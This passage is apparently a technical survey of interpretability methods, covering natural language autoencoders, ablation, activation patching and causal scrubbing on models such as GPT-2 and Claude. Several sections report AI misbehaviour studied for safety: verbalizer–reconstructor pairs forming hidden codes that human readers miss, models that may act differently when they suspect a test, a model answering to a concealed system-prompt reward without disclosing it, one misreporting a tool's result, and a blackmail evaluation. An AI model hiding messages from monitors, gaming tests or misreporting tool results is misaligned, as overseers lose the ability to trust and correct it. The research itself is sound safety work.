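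*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tested how far the reconstruction loss requires explanations to be true, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers, who were in an AI safety training programme, used Anthropic's code but asked Claude for deliberately false summaries in the warm start. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the NLA's claims against the input text. The researchers call claims that fit the text "plausible", because a true statement about the text might not describe the model's computation.

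| Summaries in the warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Final plausible claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same score, although one made about eleven times as many plausible claims. Training also made the ordinary NLA less plausible. The percentages depend on Claude's judgment, but Claude graded both NLAs, so general harshness would not explain the gap.

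Part of the reason may be that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the part of each summary about the last word still reached an FVE of 0.67. Most of an explanation may therefore contribute little to its score.

The reconstruction loss removes some kinds of irrelevant text. The researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, and training eliminated the sentence within 100 steps. It also removed nearly all the praise of Carthage that Claude had written into another set of summaries. Explanations have a length limit, and words that are the same for every activation waste space. But a false detail that varies with the input can help the reconstructor, so the same pressure doesn't remove it.

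These experiments used one small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's configuration. The NLA for Opus 4.6 does much better on plausibility. Of its claims, 64% of those about themes hold up, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Its FVE is 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen NLA.

### Which claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the false claims by having Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable statements from the Opus 4.6 explanations and compare them with the input. Most errors were near misses. For example, one input was about Korean historical records, and the explanation named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

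They also deleted claims one at a time and measured the change in reconstruction error. Deleting a true claim increased the error more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. The pattern was too noisy to identify which claims in a given explanation were true. Šekrst and Geld take the difference between the two kinds of false claim as evidence that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text's topic. On their reading, deleting true claims increases the error most because those claims are usually the closest.

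All of these claims are about the input text, so a person can check them. An auditor most wants claims about what the model is planning or believes, but neither the deletion test nor the error rates cover those.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) later found a less favourable trend in open models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, they retrained NLAs for three models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. A language-model judge rated between 76% and 93% of claims from four NLAs released by Anthropic as unsupported or contradicted by the text, though unsupported claims can still be true. Yet the explanations carried enough information for another model, given only an explanation, to pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues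 note that a model with the full input would probably also do well on tests of this kind, so Li and colleagues' comparison with a text-only baseline matters here too.

Two audits changed single claims to test whether a specific error would change the score. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) replaced each of 1,517 specific claims in explanations by Anthropic's Qwen NLA with a false alternative. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the method also missed most cases of a topic that the activation was known to contain. But reconstruction held up under paraphrasing and got much worse when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that the score depends mainly on the gist.

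Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used an NLA's reconstructor to choose between rival explanations of an activation. The reconstructor chose the right explanation over one written for a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the rival was the same explanation with one claim made false, it chose the original only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. Denamganaï treated the verbalizer's explanation as true, although it may well have contained errors already, so the result measures the reconstructor's ability to detect one more error.

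Denamganaï attributes the weakness to training, which compares each estimate with a single activation and never requires a choice between a true account and a similar false one. Lek and colleagues identify another problem, which would remain even with a perfect reconstructor. Suppose an activation points up, down, left or right with equal probability, and an explanation correctly describes it as horizontal. Left and right still average to zero, so the best single guess has the same expected squared error as it would without the explanation, and the explanation gets no reward for being informative. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards explanations that help remove the noise. On three models, it slowed the growth of unsupported claims while keeping much of the gain in usefulness.

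### Hidden codes

Since the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could develop a code that people reading the explanations would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. These changes should have lowered the score sharply if it depended on exact wording or order, but the drops were small and did not grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or shortening the text to two or three sentences lowered the score more, but those changes also remove information. Denamganaï likewise found that having an uninvolved model rewrite the text had little effect.

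These tests work well for codes based on phrasing, but a code could also use false content. For instance, a pair might use "king" to indicate a formal style, and a careful paraphrase would still mention a king. Dingeto found codes of this kind in small artificial tasks where the correct content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction depended on some false statements.

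Dingeto exposed the codes without a judge, by scoring the same explanations with a reconstructor that had never trained on that verbalizer's text. Its estimates still depended on the true statements, but much less on the coded ones. Nobody has found such codes in the released NLAs. Dingeto attributes the details missing from their explanations mainly to the activations not containing them.

### Steering with edited explanations

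An NLA can also translate an edited explanation back into an activation, which lets researchers intervene on the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it would normally complete with a line ending in "rabbit". The explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, then ran both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor. They added a scaled version of the difference between the two results to the real activation.

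The steering succeeded about half the time. When it was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

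This test doesn't need a model's judgment, because anyone can read the last word of a line. It shows that the edit produces a direction that affects the output. It is weaker evidence that the original explanation was right, because adding a "mouse" direction might promote the word "mouse" whether or not the model had planned to write "rabbit". The case for a plan is stronger here because earlier work on Haiku 3.5 found one by other methods.

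In a second experiment, the edit did not contain the desired answer. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the developer's system prompt contained a formula rewarding even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanations to state that even numbers were penalised, and steered the model with the difference. This raised the share of odd answers more than steering with a random direction did, and every answer was still a number.

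They conclude that the explanation captured a belief the model held before it chose. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the added direction carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt with the same message. On this reading, the state could be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and steering would have the same effect. The behaviour also changed with the size of the reward, and the experiment did not replicate on Anthropic's public service.

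### Testing for a belief nobody can observe

Anthropic also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, which is a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Safety tests would be misleading if a model behaved well only when it suspected a test. Claude sometimes states this suspicion, but nobody can observe it when it is unstated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken the suspicion and checked whether the NLA's explanations changed accordingly.

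For each transcript, they sampled 50 tokens from Opus 4.6's responses and had a language model grade each token's explanation. They marked the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test.

| Manipulation | Expected effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare evaluations with real use | More awareness in evaluations | Above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, against 4% in internal coding sessions |
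| Steer towards or away from awareness | More or less awareness | The expected change in all six evaluations |
| Rewrite test prompts to look more realistic | Less awareness | Equal or lower in all eleven evaluations, with several differences within noise |

In seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, the model stated no suspicion in any transcript. Anthropic's public summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

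Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. That level of agreement could still allow many false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of explanations at random, a transcript with 50 explanations would have a 78% chance of at least one. But only 2 of 50 internal coding sessions were positive, and both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the grader must wrongly flag far fewer than 3% of explanations in ordinary transcripts.

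The hand check shows that the grader's readings of the explanations are close to people's. Only the manipulations test whether the explanations are right about the model. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to all three manipulations in the same way as a belief about being tested. Some of the explanations for SWE-bench mention the benchmark's format by name, but the model could recognise that format without suspecting a test.

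In one evaluation, which gave the model the chance to blackmail an engineer, the model often said it suspected a test. The NLA explanations showed less awareness than the model's own words did. Sampling explains part of this, since 50 tokens can easily miss a short passage in a long response. But explanations of the tokens right beside the stated suspicion did not mention it either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, because a rate of 20% does not mean that the model is 20% confident it is in a test.

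### Explanations as hypotheses

In audits, Anthropic treats NLA explanations as leads. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the explanations kept mentioning Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. A search for language names, which required no grader, found the same pattern in the explanations of five transcripts, with Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish.

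This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They looked and found such data. The NLA had suggested where to look, and the evidence for the hypothesis was the data itself. (Proving that it caused the behaviour would take a further step, such as retraining without it.)

In another case, a tool rigged to give the wrong result returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 as though the tool had returned it. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and relied on that. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output, supported this. It showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool call, and that the model attended more to its earlier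 answer than to the tool's.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the main advantage of NLAs is that nobody needs to know what to ask. An auditor would probably not think to check whether the model represented an English speaker as Russian. Because there is no question, the verbalizer also gets no hint of a desired answer. They advise reading for recurring themes and confirming anything important by another method. An NLA can be a useful source of hypotheses even if most of its specific claims are wrong, provided that checking the hypotheses doesn't take too much work.

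Šekrst and Geld accept this advice but argue that it works best on claims researchers can check by other means, such as those about a rhyme or a tool call, where it is needed least. Researchers may have no independent way to check for a hidden goal in a production model, so the explanation would remain an unconfirmed hypothesis. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer might report honestly even when the target model would lie, because training rewards the verbalizer for encoding the activation. The experiments with false warm starts weaken that argument, since a verbalizer can encode an activation well while making almost no true claims.

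*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports that adding a reward for factual accuracy reduced false names in one model. The reward relied on exact matches with the input text, so it couldn't check claims about the model's reasoning. Dingeto instead trained the target model to keep chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read. In Pythia-160M, a separately trained probe ranked the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without this training. When Dingeto edited explanations to include false claims while keeping a high reconstruction score, the edits removed about 87% of the penalty for false claims, but the probe still detected those claims with an AUROC of 0.95. However, the probe covers only facts that developers chose in advance, so it can't check the unexpected claims that make NLAs attractive to auditors.

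## Ablation and activation patching

Like steering with edited explanations, ablation and activation patching test how changing an activation affects the output, but they don't require a written explanation. Researchers ablate a component by removing its contribution while the model runs, and patch it by replacing its activation with the one it had on another input. No language model has to grade the result. Much of the evidence for the IOI circuit comes from these methods.

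### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Later components still need a list of numbers as input, so something has to replace the activation. Zero ablation uses zeros. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it, perhaps because later components depend on a head's average output. Suppose that one entry in a head's output is 6 when the head has found a repeated name and 4 when it hasn't. Setting the entry to 0 removes the distinction, but it also moves the entry far below any value that later layers normally receive. (The numbers are invented.)

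Mean ablation would set the entry to about 5. The information this removes depends on which inputs are averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same wording but three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". This average keeps the information that a name belongs in a given place, but removes which name it is and whether it has occurred before.

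Resampling ablation replaces an activation with one the model actually produces on a single other input. Individual replacements can have very different effects, so *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) averaged the results over replacements from 15 alternative prompts.

### Activation patching

Activation patching uses a pair of prompts, and the difference between them determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from the same sentence in Italian locates those that deal with the language.

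For IOI, let the clean prompt be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Let the corrupted prompt end in "Mary gave a drink to", which makes John the right answer. The normalised effect of a patch is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the logit difference, Mary's score minus John's, in one of the three runs. The result is 1 if the patched run matches the clean run and 0 if it matches the corrupted one.

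Wang and colleagues copied the outputs of the four S-Inhibition Heads from corrupted prompts of this kind into clean runs. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16. Assume that the corrupted prompts on their own give −3.55, since they mirror the clean ones. The normalised effect is then

(−3.16 + 3.55) / (3.55 + 3.55) = 0.39 / 7.10 = 0.05

Changing only these four heads therefore does about 95% of what changing the giver's name in the prompt would do.

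By using other prompts as the source, Wang and colleagues separated two signals that the heads carry.

| Order of names in the source prompt | What differs from the clean prompt | Logit difference after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | Nothing | 3.55 |
| John, Mary, Mary | Which name occurs twice | 1.77 |
| John, Mary, John | Where the repeated name first occurs | −0.99 |
| Mary, John, Mary | Both | −3.16 |

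The position of the repeated name matters more than the name itself. The normalised effect would not have been useful for measuring this. When the names come in the order John, Mary, John, the right answer is still Mary, so the clean and corrupted logit differences are nearly equal, and the denominator, which is the gap between them, is close to zero.

### Path patching

A patch normally affects every later component that depends on the patched one. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to find out whether a head acts on a given destination directly or through other heads. They proceeded as follows:

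1. They ran the model on an IOI sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and stored all the activations.
2. They ran the IOI sentence again, with one head's output taken from the other version and every other head's output frozen at its stored value.
3. They recorded the value that this produced at the destination, such as the final output or the input to another head.
4. They ran the IOI sentence a last time, changing only the destination to the recorded value.

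Wang and colleagues first used the final output as the destination. Patching three heads caused a large drop in the logit difference, and they called these the Name Mover Heads. Patching two others caused a large rise, and they called these the Negative Name Mover Heads. They then made the Name Mover Heads the destination, which led them to the S-Inhibition Heads, and continued backwards from there.

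A component's direct effect is the change it causes through its direct route to the output, while its total effect also includes the responses of all later components. Ordinary ablation measures the total effect.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean one was necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use two simple circuits to show how these tests can give different answers. In one circuit, the output is right only if components A and B both carry the clean signal, while in the other it is right if either component does.

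| Circuit | Clean A in a corrupted run | Corrupted A in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The behaviour breaks |
| A or B | The behaviour returns | No effect, because B is still clean |

Restoring a behaviour by patching can also make a circuit look smaller than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. The head is a necessary part of the circuit, but patching in the neuron's clean activation is enough to restore the answer because that activation already reflects the information the head copied.

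The published faithfulness figure for IOI comes from a test of sufficiency. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every pair of head and token position outside the circuit, leaving only 1.1% of pairs active, spread across 26 heads. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, or 87% of the original. Sentences with unrelated names should give a logit difference of about zero between Mary and John, so the normalised effect should also be about 0.87. The neuron blocks kept running, and the model cannot do the task without those after the first layer. The 26 heads are therefore nearly sufficient only in combination with the neuron blocks and the average outputs of the other heads.

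A smaller circuit, without the Backup and Negative Name Mover Heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit was 0.46 away. Leaving out heads that lower the right answer's score can offset leaving out heads that raise it, which Heimersheim and Nanda call an unsolved problem for judging circuits.

Wang and colleagues tested each circuit for what they call completeness by removing the same heads from it and from the full model, then comparing the two. The smaller circuit did badly because it lacked the backup heads that the full model still had. The 26-head circuit did well when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. Only the deliberate search described earlier produced a large gap between that circuit and the full model.

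The evidence that the circuit's heads are necessary is more conditional. Removing the three Name Mover Heads reduces the model's logit difference by only 5%, so the model can work without them. However, for each of the circuit's 26 heads, Wang and colleagues found a set of other heads to remove first. With that set gone, removing the head as well changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. The circuit is therefore unlikely to contain irrelevant heads, although some of its heads contribute very little.

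### How the ablation affects the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices behind any ablation score. Researchers decide how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what values to insert, and at which token positions. They also decide whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices.

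Miller and colleagues then varied the test of the IOI circuit.

| Change to the test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Higher |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Average over more reference sentences | Higher |
| Use sentences that name the giver first instead of the recipient | Higher |

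Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, so ablating all other connections at those positions would fit their hypothesis best. This ablation gave a median score well over 100%, which means the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model did.

A circuit's score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives substantially higher scores for IOI. Miller and colleagues also found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences, a few of which scored tens of thousands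 of percent.

The choice of ablation can even change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a short program, so they knew its algorithm. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections matters only because it carries the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroys this information and breaks the model, so the connection is part of the circuit. Resampling replaces the positions with identical ones from another input, so nothing changes and the connection is not part of the circuit. Other researchers had run three automatic circuit-finding methods with resampling but compared the results with the zero-ablation circuit, so the methods seemed to make errors. When Miller and colleagues applied all three methods to connections and compared the results with the resampling circuit, the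 results matched it perfectly.

Different kinds of ablation can be valid for different circuits. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for an IOI circuit that includes the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for one that only chooses between the names. But a faithfulness score means little unless researchers report which ablation they used, and two circuits' scores of 87% are not comparable if researchers tested the circuits differently.

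### Activations outside the normal range

An ablation may have a large effect because it removed something the model used, or because it gave later layers an input unlike any they received in training. Replacing activations with zeros or random noise is most likely to cause the second problem. Replacing them with their mean can cause it too, because the mean may be a value the model never produces. For example, if a head's output is always 1 or −1, its mean may be 0.

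Heimersheim and Nanda expect patching in activations from another prompt to keep the model closer to its normal range. Causal scrubbing, which tests whole hypotheses, resamples activations partly for the same reason. The model can still leave that range, because the patched run combines activations from two prompts, and there may be no single prompt that produces that combination.

General damage to the model can look like a successful patch. A corrupted prompt usually makes the model confident in the wrong answer. If a patch disrupts the model and makes its predictions more uniform, the wrong answer's score falls and the logit difference improves. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the scores of the two answers separately.

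### Compensation by later layers

Wang and colleagues suspected that the Backup Name Mover Heads resulted from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found similar compensation, which they call the Hydra effect, in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout.

"The Hydra Effect" used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, the researchers ablated one layer at a time and measured every later layer's direct effect on the score of the model's top answer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the direct effect of layer 20. Some late neuron blocks, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less after an ablation. Together, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost score in the middle layers, where compensation was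 strongest.

Ablating a layer there that directly contributed 2 points to the score would therefore lower the score by about 0.6 points. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an effect of this size is usually still visible. But the 5% drop from ablating the Name Mover Heads shows that compensation can be almost complete, so a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

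Path patching avoids part of the problem by freezing the other heads so they cannot compensate. However, measuring only direct effects misses components that act through later ones. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. They also ask whether to credit a behaviour to the layer that normally produces it or to the circuits that would replace that layer, a question that measurement alone doesn't settle.

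### Patching a dormant pathway

Ablation can miss a component that matters when other components compensate for its loss. Patching can also make something appear to matter when the model doesn't normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction within an activation.

Let a and b be a component's activations on inputs A and B. Let v be a direction of length 1, and let p(A) and p(B) be the amounts of a and b that lie along v. Patching from A into B along v gives

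patched activation = b + (p(A) − p(B)) · v

Suppose that each activation has two entries, with a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0), and that later layers read only the second. The first entry distinguishes the inputs but has no influence on the output. The second could influence the output but is the same for both inputs. Now let v = (1, 1)/√2, which mixes the two. Then p(A) = 1/√2 and p(B) = −1/√2, and the patched activation is

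(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The patch changes the second entry from 0 to 1, which changes the output. Neither input uses that pathway in an ordinary run, even though the patch appears to have copied a feature from A to B. Makelov and colleagues call the first entry's direction "disconnected" and the second's "dormant".

Researchers often find a direction by training it to have the desired effect on the output, and this method can pick out such a mixture. Makelov and colleagues used the method to find a direction in one of GPT-2 small's neuron blocks that seemed to encode the positions of the names in IOI, although Wang and colleagues' analysis implied that the block contributed very little. Further experiments on the mechanism supported another direction they found for the same information elsewhere in the model. They tested for an illusion by removing the part of a direction that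 later weights ignore and patching only the rest. They considered a direction suspect if most of its effect disappeared.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this test also rejects undisputed directions. They applied it to a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. For an input x, the network's three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Both sides agree that the third unit carries the signal. Patching that unit from a run on 5 into a run on 1 raises the output from 1 to 5. Patching only the part of this direction that the output weights read raises the output by just 0.8, or 20% of the full effect.

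Wu and colleagues also question the IOI result. Patching the neuron-block directions produced the predicted answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 does the task correctly in 91.6%. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had measured the change in logit difference, which can be large even when the answer stays the same.

The reply shows that the test can give false alarms and that the IOI example is weaker than it first appeared. It does not refute the two-entry example, where a patch changes the output through a pathway the network does not use in ordinary runs. Wu and colleagues would call this a discovery about the network's geometry, not an illusion. That may be right for a claim about what the network can do under intervention, but the effect of one patched direction is not enough evidence to show how the network normally produces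 its answers.

### Controls for a single ablation

Ablation code may also fail to remove the intended component. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in existing code for ablating attention heads in GPT-2. The model joins the outputs of a layer's heads end to end, then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them together. To ablate one head, the code has to zero that head's section before the multiplication. The code Huang found zeroed a section of the same size afterwards, which removes an arbitrary slice of the mixture.

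Huang ran both versions on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The task was to complete a repeated sequence of four words, such as "river chair green music. river chair green". The effects of the two versions were nearly uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. One of these versions is wrong, unlike any of the choices that Miller and colleagues compared, but the mistake can't be detected from the ranking of heads it produces.

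Huang argues that even a correct ablation needs several controls:

- a test that the code removes the intended head and nothing else;
- a continuous score with room to move (GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the word sequences right and none of the arithmetic problems used for comparison, so Huang measured the log-probability of the right answer instead of accuracy);
- separate data for choosing the heads and for measuring their effect;
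- a comparison with randomly chosen heads, including heads from the same layers.

With these controls, ablating the top five heads one at a time lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.412 on new data. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for heads from the same layers, and none of the 1,000 random sets had an average drop as large as that of the top five.

Evidence that the heads were specific to copying was weaker. Their effect was larger on copying than on arithmetic, but about 8% of random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference. In a bigger rerun, 27% did. The selected heads in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, passed this test. The heads in GPT-2 small may matter for many tasks, not just copying.

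Huang used only zero ablation and did not check whether mean ablation or resampling would give the same result. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where zeroing a head can disturb all later layers. None is among the Induction Heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, although induction is the usual explanation for this kind of copying. Zero ablation may exaggerate the importance of early heads. Other components may also compensate for ablated Induction Heads and hide their importance. The experiment does not test either possibility.

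### What observation, intervention and counterfactuals support

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many interpretability claims are stronger than their kind of evidence can support. They apply a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Type of claim | Example | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
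|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | A layer's activations predict whether the model refuses | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses | This edit affects refusals under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the edit will work against new ways of evading refusals |
| Counterfactual | On a harmful prompt that the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in that run | The change would work on other prompts |

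A label that predicts when a feature is active has only observational support, however high its score. Ablating a circuit provides interventional evidence, but only for the ablation and prompts chosen, and it does not rule out other circuits that could explain the behaviour.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. McGrath and colleagues point out that neural networks do have one advantage over most subjects of causal research, because researchers know every parameter and can repeat a run with any activation changed. They can therefore test a claim about the effect of a specific edit to a specific run by making that edit. A claim such as "the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful" is harder to test, because someone first has to decide which change to the activations amounts to recognising harm.

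### What an intervention leaves to judgment

An intervention can measure how much a component affects a particular score on particular prompts, but someone has to choose the prompts and the score and name the component's role. If a language model makes these choices, as in Khan and colleagues' system, the measured result still depends on its judgment.

The choice of prompts determines which components patching can find. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find components that distinguish the two people. It will miss any component that makes the answer a country, because that component does the same thing in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow differences between prompts for exploring a circuit and a wide range of differences for confirming one, but the researcher still has to think of the differences that matter.

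Scores also capture some effects and miss others. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" doesn't change when a head raises both logits equally. The probability of "Mary" would reflect that head's effect, but the same increase of 2 in the "Mary" logit can add 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the rest of the model's activity. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, though they suggest computing several measures and checking where the results differ.

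The names given to heads go furthest beyond the measurements. Wang and colleagues' circuit would have the same faithfulness score, 87%, whatever its heads were called. They named the Name Mover Heads only after checking where those heads attend and what they copy. The Backup Name Mover Heads are a looser group. Wang and colleagues selected eight heads using a threshold they describe as arbitrary, and only four of them closely resemble the Name Mover Heads. Two others attend to Mary and John equally and copy both names, and another mostly copies John, the wrong answer.

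## Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, introduced a test whose score depends on how researchers describe a model's components, unlike a circuit's faithfulness score. Researchers write down what each important part of the model represents. The method then swaps activations between inputs that this description treats as equivalent and measures how well the model still performs.

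At the time, researchers judged an interpretability result by studying the explanation and the model closely and forming an opinion. Redwood Research wanted something closer to property-based testing, in which a programmer states a property a program should have and software generates the test cases. In causal scrubbing, the swaps follow mechanically from the hypothesis, so nobody has to design a separate ablation for each claim, and neither a person nor a language model grades the description.

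### The two graphs

A hypothesis has three parts:

- The model graph divides the network into nodes, each of which is a computation, with arrows showing which results feed into which. It must give the same output as the network on every input in the data.
- The interpretation graph is a simpler calculation that a person can understand. Its nodes compute features of the input, such as whether the first number is above 3.
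- The correspondence matches each node of the interpretation graph to its own node in the model graph. Every arrow in the interpretation graph must also have a counterpart in the model graph.

Any part of the model graph without a counterpart is unimportant under the hypothesis.

The correspondence implies only that an activation can be swapped between any two inputs on which the corresponding feature has the same value. It doesn't specify how the activation encodes that feature. Causal scrubbing therefore tests how a description divides the inputs, not its exact meaning. "The first number is above 3" and "the first number is 3 or below" divide the inputs the same way, so a node would get the same score with either description.

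### Which swaps a hypothesis allows

Redwood Research illustrates the method with a network that receives three numbers and should output True if the first or the second is above 3. Nodes A, B and C process the numbers, and node D combines their results. The hypothesis is that A checks whether the first number is above 3, B does the same for the second, and D computes whether at least one check succeeded. Under this hypothesis, node C and the third number don't matter.

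The right answer is True for both inputs, (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). The table shows which activations the hypothesis lets us copy from the second input into a run on the first.

| Node | Feature | On (5, 6, 7) | On (8, 0, 4) | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First number above 3 | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| B | Second number above 3 | Yes | No | Not allowed |
| C | None | – | – | Allowed |
| D | At least one above 3 | Yes | Yes | Allowed |

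The hypothesis also allows swaps within a node's inputs. Since A should depend only on the first number, the second and third numbers that enter A can come from any input. The same goes for the first and third numbers that enter B.

### The algorithm

Activation patching would usually make one of these swaps at a time. Causal scrubbing makes as many as the hypothesis allows in a single run, working backwards from the output:

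1. Draw a reference input at random from the data and keep its correct answer for scoring.
2. Start at the output node and look at each node that feeds into it.
3. If that node has a counterpart in the interpretation graph, draw a random input on which the feature has the same value as on the current reference input. Treat this new input as the reference for that node, and repeat the procedure for the nodes that feed into it.
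4. If the node has no counterpart, use its activation on a completely random input. All the unimportant nodes that feed into the same node share one random input.
5. Compute each node from the activations gathered in this way, ending with the output, and compare the output with the correct answer from step 1.
6. Repeat with many reference inputs and average the results.

Here is one run of the toy example, starting from (5, 6, 7). (The other inputs are invented.)

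| Where the replacement goes | What it must have in common | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
| D | At least one number above 3, as in (5, 6, 7) | (2, 9, 1) |
| A | First number not above 3, as in (2, 9, 1) | (1, 8, 5) |
| B | Second number above 3, as in (2, 9, 1) | (7, 4, 0) |
| C | Nothing | (0, 3, 6) |
| Second and third numbers entering A | Nothing | (6, 2, 8) |
| First and third numbers entering B | Nothing | (3, 0, 9) |

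Node A therefore runs on (1, 2, 8), B on (3, 4, 9) and C on (0, 3, 6). If the hypothesis is right, A's check fails, B's succeeds, and D outputs True, the correct answer for (5, 6, 7). Every number that entered the network came from an input other than (5, 6, 7), and the run preserved only the information that the hypothesis treats as important.

A worse hypothesis would leave out B. The algorithm would then fill B with activations from random inputs, and the network would often output False on inputs such as (0, 6, 1).

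The procedure can be slow because it recomputes a node for every path from that node to the output. A graph with ten layers of two nodes each, where every node feeds both nodes of the next layer, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths from the first layer to the last. Redwood Research acknowledged that the computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

### Loss recovered

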